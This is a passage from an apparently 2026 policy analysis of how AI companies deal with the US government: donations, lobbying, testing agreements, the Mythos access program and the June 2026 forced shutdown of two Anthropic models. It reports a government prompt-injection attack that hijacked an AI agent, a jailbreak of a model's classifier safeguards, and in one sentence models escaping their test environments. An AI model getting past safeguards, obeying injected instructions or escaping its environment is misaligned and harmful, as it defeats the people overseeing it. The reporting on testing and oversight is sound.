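Altman kept his standing with Trump after Musk returned, and sat beside the president at the G7 summit in June 2026. Despite this access, by October OpenAI was a target of a developing Federal Trade Commission investigation, as was Anthropic, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

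### Amodei's answer to David Sacks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started from a worse position. He had supported Kamala Harris in 2024, and in 2025 he publicly opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which failed in Congress. Sacks, then the White House lead on AI, wanted state AI laws blocked.

In October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He meant that the company was frightening the public to get rules that would burden its smaller competitors. A couple of days later he added that Anthropic had deliberately presented itself as "a foe of the Trump administration." The second accusation is more dangerous for a company that sells to the government, because officials can overlook a policy disagreement when awarding a contract but may not want to give one to an opponent of the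 administration.

Amodei replied the following Tuesday in a blog post. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, he cited Anthropic's federal contracts, its public support for Trump's AI Action Plan and its hiring of former Trump officials. He also said that Anthropic shared the administration's preference for a national AI standard over a patchwork of state laws, and that he had proposed one months earlier. He quoted Vice President Vance's view that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and wrote that this "perfectly captures our view."

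Most of this could be checked, so it was a better answer than a declaration of goodwill. But Amodei did not concede the main disagreement. Anthropic still supported California's rules because it did not think the country could wait for Congress. The White House had little reason to be satisfied, since it wanted state laws gone.

On December 4 Amodei met administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators in Washington. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that they discussed AI policy, export controls and the importance of America and its allies winning the AI race. An Anthropic spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive."

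Amodei argued in Washington that strict limits on chip sales to China were necessary to keep the American lead. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was there the same week arguing the opposite, and Huang saw Trump himself. On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is far more powerful than the chips Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China. The decision went against Amodei's position despite his meetings. Trump may have made up his mind before either man arrived, so the timing doesn't show that Huang changed it.

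Anthropic kept some access even during its dispute with the Pentagon. In April 2026 Amodei met Wiles and Bessent.

### The White House gathering of September 29, 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump brought AI companies together at the White House to sign a voluntary safety accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Huang sat beside the president. The guests also included Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

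Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." He told reporters that it was "almost like a constitution," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, also signed but told reporters that the document was only "a start." He chose his words carefully, since refusing to sign would have left Anthropic as the only leading American developer outside the agreement.

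All six companies had access that day, but probably not equal influence over the text. According to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the pact at a state dinner the week before. Warren and Blumenthal, again citing press reports, wrote that Zuckerberg had played a central role and that Huang had helped to win over the other companies. If these accounts are right, the idea went from a dinner to a presidential signature in about a week, which a government affairs department working through aides and trade associations could hardly achieve.

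Officials later held it against Amodei that he had sat with the president at the gathering without mentioning incidents on government websites involving Anthropic's models.

### Political money

Companies and executives can also seek access by giving money to people and groups that officials care about. Companies that hold federal contracts may not give to candidates, parties or super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate their advertising with candidates. A contractor's executives can still give their own money. The ban also does not cover donations to a nonprofit advocacy group or to an inaugural committee, which pays for a new president's ceremonies.

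| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Personal | Groups supporting Trump and other Republicans | More than $250 million | 2024 |
| Sam Altman | Personal | Trump's inaugural committee | $1 million | For January 2025 |
| Meta | Company | Trump's inaugural committee | $1 million | For January 2025 |
| Google | Company | Trump's inaugural committee | $1 million | For January 2025 |
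| Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Personal | MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC | $25 million | 2025 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million | 2026 |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $20 million | February 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Personal | Public First Action | $1 million | By October 2026 |

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that started in August 2025 and supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI. It has raised more than $140 million. Brockman was among its first donors. Its other main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $50 million in 2026.

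Brockman's gifts are legally his own, but they are hard to separate from OpenAI. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, advised him on his political spending and discussed the idea for the network with Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs before it started. Brockman has said the donations serve OpenAI's mission. A candidate facing the network's advertisements might naturally blame the company.

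Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in 2025 to counter Leading the Future. The group supports AI transparency rules and export controls on chips, and opposes preemption of state laws. Anthropic later explained that the group could not spend the $20 million it had donated on election advertisements. The donation can still increase the group's election spending, because using it to pay researchers and rent leaves more of the other donors' money for elections.

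The two networks spent the most on the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and computer scientist. By late October 2026, Leading the Future had spent $8.16 million against him, and Public First Action and its allied committees had spent $13.16 million for him, about half of their election spending. Brockman and Amodei were thus helping to pay for opposite sides of a dispute about how to regulate their companies, although nobody can trace a particular advertisement to a particular donor.

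It is hard to tell how much access these donations bought. Many of the chief executives at the September 2025 dinner had given to Trump's inauguration fund, but they also ran some of the world's largest companies and would probably have been invited anyway. Brockman and Amodei, who had funded opposing sides, were both at the White House table in September 2026.

Political donations can also annoy the politicians they are meant to please. Leading the Future irritated the White House soon after it started. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been press secretary to Chuck Schumer, now the Democratic leader in the Senate, and the network went on to support Democrats as well as Republicans. Supporting both parties made sense for an industry that expected to need both, but it was unwelcome to a president who wanted loyalty to his own party.

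### The complaints of October 2026

On October 5, 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei about his warnings on AI. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) quotes the letter at length. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Moreno wrote that investors were discussing a valuation close to $2 trillion. He said he did not understand how the company could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives," and Amodei had said he agreed with Coxon on more than he disagreed. Moreno also cited Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly." He wanted Amodei to explain how the technology could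 defend the country against the threats it created.

Other politicians complained to Curi later that month that AI executives alternate between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same public appearance, which makes an unpopular industry even harder to defend. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said the executives were "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to sell AI's benefits. Ro Khanna, a House Democrat from California, instead accused Altman of telling the world to accept some bad things for the sake of the technology, and said that billionaires could not be trusted to keep people safe. More optimistic messaging might therefore satisfy Curtis but make Khanna more suspicious.

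Congressional and regulatory staff also disliked the timing of Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements. The companies tended to publish bad news on Friday evenings and long essays at weekends, giving officials the kind of surprise they most want to avoid. Regulators could not tell whether the companies were burying damaging stories before selling shares or simply had inexperienced teams.

Anthropic's representatives had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill on frontier AI safety before Politico published it on October 16. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon,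 a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models, and would have to report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

Safety advocates, who had usually been Anthropic's allies, were angry. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. He thought it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. For example, if evaluators considered a model dangerous but couldn't show that a disaster was imminent, the government would apparently have to let it through. Anthropic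 also had an obvious interest in limiting the government's power in this way, since the Commerce Department had forced two of its models offline four months earlier.

The other problem was that the draft bill overrode state laws. Anthropic had broadly opposed such preemption, and officials may have heard it defend California's right to regulate in the exchange with Sacks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had promised by October 20 to revise the bill. Curi found that officials trusted Anthropic less because one of its senior public policy staff had walked back parts of it.

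Anthropic had answers to much of this. It told Politico that the bill set out proposals it had been making openly to federal and state lawmakers since June. It told Curi that it opposes preemption unless rigorous federal rules replace the state ones, so a bill that combined preemption with such rules was at least consistent in principle. The threshold of 50 deaths, which sounded callous, resembles one already in California law. These replies are reasonable, but few people who had read only the headlines would have known about them. Circulating a confidential draft also meant that Politico explained the bill to the public before Anthropic did.

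OpenAI faced similar but milder distrust. Bores called its policy proposals vague and said the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had worked with both parties, the administration and statehouses, and was talking to people around the country about AI's benefits.

### Why executives might warn the public anyway

Curi summarized the advice from Washington as "do less," which is probably sound for a company that only wants contracts and permissions. But Amodei has said for years that he thinks the danger from AI is real. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a 38-page essay he published in January 2026, which warned of civilization-level damage unless governments and companies acted quickly and well. If a chief executive believes this but talks only about cures and economic growth, the public and its representatives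 are making decisions without information he thinks they need.

Moreno used the sale of shares against Amodei, but it strengthens this argument. Companies that sell shares have to tell investors about serious risks, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It would be strange to warn shareholders about a danger but not the other people it might harm. Moreno could reply that he wanted a better balance, not silence, and he does ask Amodei in his letter to talk about defenses. But an executive who believes the defenses are not yet good enough cannot honestly give him the reassurance he wants.

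Public warnings have also had some effect. After Coxon resigned, one House Democrat said that Congress should "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who has generally favored light regulation, called the risk "scary as hell," according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. But they were responding to a researcher who had just given up his job, not a chief executive preparing to sell shares. When executives also called for regulation, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the warnings were meeting "political intransigence."

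Sacks's old accusation explains part of the difference. A company's warning can be sincere and still serve its interests, by making its product seem powerful or by leading to rules that established developers can afford more easily than new ones. Listeners cannot see an executive's motives, so they look at what the speaker loses by giving the warning. Coxon lost his position over his. Anthropic has lost goodwill in the White House over its warnings, which counts in its favor, but the draft bill made people wonder whether the company would accept rules that burden it too. Critics can also use a warning against the company. Sacks responded to Coxon by calling for a pause in Anthropic's share sale until someone had investigated the claims.

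Officials also disagree about whether executives talk too much about danger. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that their companies were losing control of the technology, with "potentially cataclysmic results" (Office of Senator Sanders, 2026). Two months later, Senator Moreno told one of the three to stop alarming people. No message could have pleased both senators, but a company can give them both the same one.

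Amodei has continued his public warnings, publishing another essay in late November with "five central elements" for AI legislation. *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay* (Parks, 2026) linked the essay to the coming Democratic Congress. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a conservative account, reported that Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

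### Closeness to Trump after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, and won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Trump can still veto their bills, so they cannot easily pass laws he opposes (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). AI companies therefore need the White House as much as before, but critics of their relationship with it have gained the power to ask questions.

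Some Democrats had made the executives' closeness to Trump a campaign issue. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut told Curi in October that Americans hated to see the president "cozying up to tech billionaires," and that Democrats should attack the industry's political money. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. If Democrats draw the same conclusion, having been photographed at the White House table will be a liability for the executives for at least two years.

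Musk is the most exposed to Democratic scrutiny. *US political divisions cloud AI industry outlook* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Fox News in reporting that Jamie Raskin, a senior House Democrat, expects at least one committee to investigate DOGE. JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, also wants an investigation but has reservations about aiming it at Musk in particular. Brockman's $25 million donation to MAGA Inc. is public record, and any Democrat questioning OpenAI can bring it up. Anthropic has less of this history, which should get it meetings, though the fight over its draft bill may make them less friendly than it would have expected a few months earlier. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reported that leading Democrats were demanding new restrictions in late November after reports of safety alarms inside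 the frontier companies.

Executives have begun to adjust to the election result. Within ten days, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, was recasting his politics, according to Radauskas (2026) in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp shifts as Democrats gain power*. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advised AI companies to use the weeks before January to review their past dealings with the government, check that they are keeping the right documents, prepare for inquiries, and make sure that any voluntary commitments match what they are telling Congress and state attorneys general. Democrats may soon ask the six companies that signed Trump's accord to show that they have kept it.

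Warren and Blumenthal already asked the first questions in their October letter. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee and will probably chair it from January, so she may be able to ask those questions again with a subpoena.

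## Briefings, testing and early access to models

A technical test lets officials check whether a company's claims are true, which a dinner or a donation does not. If a company says that outsiders cannot hijack its new AI agent, a program that operates a computer on someone's behalf, government engineers can try to hijack it. They learn whether the company was right and, if it wasn't, how the company responds. Engineers on both sides also get to know people they can call later.

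In 2025, OpenAI gave CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, early access to ChatGPT Agent. The testers found two security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit them because of other protections. CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique that feeds the agent malicious instructions, and its attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Although its engineers had been wrong, the episode probably raised the testers' trust in the company, which had given them early access and acted quickly on their findings.

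### Testing agreements

In 2023 leading developers promised the Biden White House that they would test their systems before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic went further by signing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. *OpenAI and Anthropic Open Up to US AI Safety Institute*, by the news site Decrypt, reported that the agreements let the institute assess the risks and capabilities of the companies' models. The institute could examine major new models before and after their release. Later that year it worked with its British counterpart to test a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results. The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025 but kept the agreements.

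By May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed similar agreements covering risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to a blog post, therustproof's *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (2026). Much less is public about what these three companies have shared than about the tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

CAISI can tell the company and other officials what it found, but it cannot stop a release, so the post's term "federal gatekeeper" is too strong. Its findings matter most when an office with more power is waiting for them. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models offline, CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first fixes inadequate, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, and Anthropic had to make more.

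### Classified work and one-dollar subscriptions

Companies cannot test some risks alone, such as those involving nuclear weapons, because the facts they would need are secret. From 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, tested Claude in a classified setting. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could share outside that setting, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones. In August 2025 the company reported that the filter was 96 percent accurate in early tests. This arrangement did not require the agency to reveal its secrets or Anthropic to hand over its users' conversations.

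This kind of work is easier when the company has employees with security clearances. Government testers may be able to tell an engineer without a clearance only that a model failed, not how, which makes the problem hard to fix. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a memo from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise developers to obtain or maintain clearances before they take part in classified evaluations. The companies don't publish how many cleared employees they have.

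The cheapest form of cooperation is a subscription. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, arranged for agencies to get a year of OpenAI's or Anthropic's chatbot for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI charged 42 cents. The companies gave up revenue so that federal employees would get used to their products before the price went up. A subscription is a weak test of a chatbot, because an employee can find out whether it summarizes a regulation correctly but not whether it would help a criminal break into a bank.

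Such arrangements don't protect a company in a political dispute either. In early 2026, the administration ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's models when the company and the Pentagon could not agree on a contract.

### Who could use Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that the administration wanted. Mythos can find unknown flaws in software and combine several of them into a working attack. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and instead gave selected organizations access through a program called Glasswing, so that they could fix their own software before hackers found the same flaws.

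On April 17, weeks after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Amodei met officials at the White House, which wanted wider access to the model. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive," according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

Anthropic then widened the program in steps. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account, relying partly on The Washington Post for the last two steps.

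| Step | Organizations added | The government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in April | 12 US technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft | Anthropic coordinated with national security agencies |
| First expansion | About 40 US software companies | Anthropic consulted security agencies |
| Second expansion | 111 organizations, many of them overseas | The administration approved Anthropic's list |
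| Third expansion | About 50 more | Anthropic told officials after it had expanded the list |

Officials had approved a list of 111 names, then learned that it had grown to about 160. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. According to the Post, the longer list and this company's presence on it damaged trust between Anthropic and the national security agencies. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable, the safeguarded version of Mythos, on June 9. The relationship was therefore in trouble before anyone found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable.

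A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic several weeks earlier to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic did so quickly. Other news organizations suggested that the telecommunications company was SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis" for linking it with China.

If the source is right, Anthropic responded well to the request, but that doesn't explain why it added about 50 organizations before telling officials. It may have thought it didn't need permission. No law required the administration's approval, and Herrera and Nolan do not report that Anthropic promised to clear every addition in advance. The expansion also didn't stay secret for long. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic publicly announced on June 2 that it had added another 150 organizations, close to the combined total of the last two steps.

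Still, by submitting the earlier list for approval, Anthropic had given officials reason to expect that it would submit the next one too. Foreign access was also the security agencies' biggest worry. Submitting 50 more names would probably have delayed the expansion, but the agencies could have objected to the Korean company before it received the model.

### The executive order on AI and cybersecurity

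On the same day, June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He had been due to sign a stricter draft in late May, but Sacks and others objected, according to a consultant cited by PPC Land. Some industry officials had wanted to cut the testing window to 14 days but got 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added the commerce secretary to the officials the NSA must consult, and Commerce became central to the argument over Anthropic ten days later.

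Suppose a developer has finished a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Under the order, the process works as follows:

1. The government measures the model's hacking ability with a classified set of tests.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model is strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model."
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, with protection for its trade secrets.
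4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners," chosen together with the government, before a broader release.

Agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, may also get access. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute fixes.

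The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and a developer can decline to take part without penalty. But Levi and colleagues warn that a company that declines may find it harder to win government contracts, get early help from federal cybersecurity programs or become a trusted partner. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) also called the framework "voluntary in form" and pointed to the large apparatus behind it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order.

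By the time Anthropic's models returned on July 1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold, and the company was in daily technical discussions with the government about releasing it. The order gave nobody the power to hold the model back, but OpenAI had just seen the government take Anthropic's models off the market, so waiting was the cautious choice. A source told Axios that OpenAI had no visibility into Anthropic's talks with the White House, so it was negotiating without knowing what officials had accepted from its main competitor.

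Daily talks let engineers and officials get to know one another and give the company a chance to correct misunderstandings before officials act on them. But the talks are a poor substitute for a procedure with known deadlines. People familiar with the discussions told Axios that the government still needed a clear process for approving models, with timelines and standards for transparency.

In September OpenAI planned a staged release from the start. It said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's most powerful hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This plan is close to the sequence in the executive order.

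By then the administration had produced a more detailed framework but had not published it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies reviewed it at the White House on August 4. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, called the decision not to publish it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The rules appear to have had some effect anyway. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He didn't name the models, so outsiders can't judge whether the administration had good reasons.

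### What the companies promised in September

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29 works differently, because most of the checking happens inside the companies. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

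- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
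- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and acknowledged that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The second and third layers could produce evidence that builds trust. But the reports go to the board, and the quoted text doesn't require a company to show them to the government, so an official who wants to know whether a company has kept its promise would have to ask. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

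The companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connected the passage on hacking to recent incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of their test environments. That passage is specific enough for someone to notice a breach, but it is much harder to tell when a company's controls are no longer "robust."

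Officials can still cite the accord as a standard for the companies. Clayton, the administration's AI czar, wrote on December 5 that the companies had to act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord." He was responding to a discovery that the companies had reported to the government themselves.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. AI models have become good at mathematics, so developers now test whether the models can solve these problems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

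Companies shared other results with the government privately. Starting in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, according to VandeHei. This stayed secret for months. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

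The government's response is disputed. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the story, dates the request to some weeks earlier. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked the labs to pause, but wrote that it was unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed the reports on December 8 and said it was not slowing AI.

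The public heard about the problem in a confusing order. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, the new kind designed to withstand quantum computers. Outside cryptographers said the attack was not practical. Two days later the NSA urged everyone to move to post-quantum encryption immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. People could easily conclude that the government was telling them to adopt encryption that AI had just weakened. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

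On December 5 the two companies tried to clear this up in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both published. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's recently published work, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat. The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. The White House shared the statement online along with Clayton's.

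The companies did not mention a request to pause, but they defended their research. They wrote that systems earn trust "by surviving repeated attempts to break them" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If the NSA did ask for a pause, the companies were politely disagreeing with it in public.

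The episode is good evidence that the companies and the government can work together on something sensitive. The companies volunteered bad news about a technology that other people depend on, and the government had time to prepare a warning. But the claim that the companies acted "promptly" relies on their own account, because they decided not to publish the exact dates of their discoveries. The NSA presumably knows when it was first told, but it may also have to take the companies' word for when their researchers first knew.

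### How independent the testers are

A tester's report that a model is safe is credible only if outsiders believe the tester would also have reported that it was unsafe. That is harder to believe of CAISI, now CAISSI, since its staff began reporting informally to a White House office. Two former officials described this arrangement to the Associated Press, but neither they nor the critics quoted in the article, which ABC News published, gave an example of a finding that the White House had changed.

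A less troubling explanation is that the move was partly Commerce's own idea. According to Reuters, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center about six months before October. The conflict of interest would still remain, since the White House wants American companies to lead the world in AI and would now be close to the people who might report that an American model is dangerous.

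Publishing the test results would help more than any change in who reports to whom. The AP compared the center with the federal highway safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. If CAISI now told the White House that a model had passed, outside researchers could not examine the method or repeat the test. The company would gain little from a good result, except with officials who had seen the details.

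The center also depends on the companies it examines, because they give it models voluntarily and its budget is too small for it to do much without their help. That gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, even if no politician interferes. The NSA is much stronger, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models thoroughly. But its work is mostly secret, and it has its own interest in codebreaking. The June episode reflects well on both agencies, since they apparently told Anthropic that its first repairs weren't good enough. It is weaker evidence that they would give an unwelcome answer about a company the White House liked.

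### Advantages for companies already inside

Early access to a model such as Mythos has commercial value. A bank or software company in the program can find its weak points months before a competitor outside it. Starting with large companies makes sense because a flaw in Microsoft's software can expose millions of customers, and each additional user makes a leak more likely. But the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, and both are likely to think first of organizations they already know. The executive order names rural hospitals and community banks as possible recipients but does not guarantee them access.

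AI developers that are not yet on good terms with the government face a similar problem. The companies at the August meeting saw the testing framework and could comment on it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy that the framework was kept private. OpenAI employs former defense officials who know whom to ask about the rules and may be able to discuss the classified parts. A startup with 30 employees and no security clearances may have to plan its release and give investors a date without knowing whether its model will count as covered.

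## June 2026: an emergency that took two models offline

On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. By Friday night the government had forced the company to take it offline, along with its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Officials had wanted an answer from Anthropic within 90 minutes, and the two sides still disagree about the answer it gave. Most accounts of that Friday come from anonymous sources in the government and close to Anthropic.

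The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners. Less than three months before the general release, the company had decided that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the month before the release, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

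The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, such as a programmer's question about weak spots in her own code. Anthropic calls this group of requests the "safety margin." A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something within the margin, while a more serious one gets it to do something dangerous. The worst kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of dangerous behavior. Anthropic warned at the release that probably no model can resist every jailbreak. Much of the argument in June was about which kind of jailbreak Amazon had found.

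### From the release to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers tested Fable that week, found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent. Jassy did so the same day. He also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, including those of Anthropic's competitors, but the government acted only against Anthropic.

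At least five companies besides Amazon called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five companies other than Amazon had also found the workaround.

| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
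| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 13–14 | Anthropic's leaders telephone officials, and its senior technical staff travel to Washington |
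| June 16 | The first talks in Washington end without an agreement |
| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable returns worldwide |

Lutnick's letter required a government license before any foreign national could use either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the "deemed export" standard, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it. The letter did not literally order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and some of its own employees were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing what the letter meant in practice. Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal, according to a US official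 cited by Axios.

### What each side says about Friday

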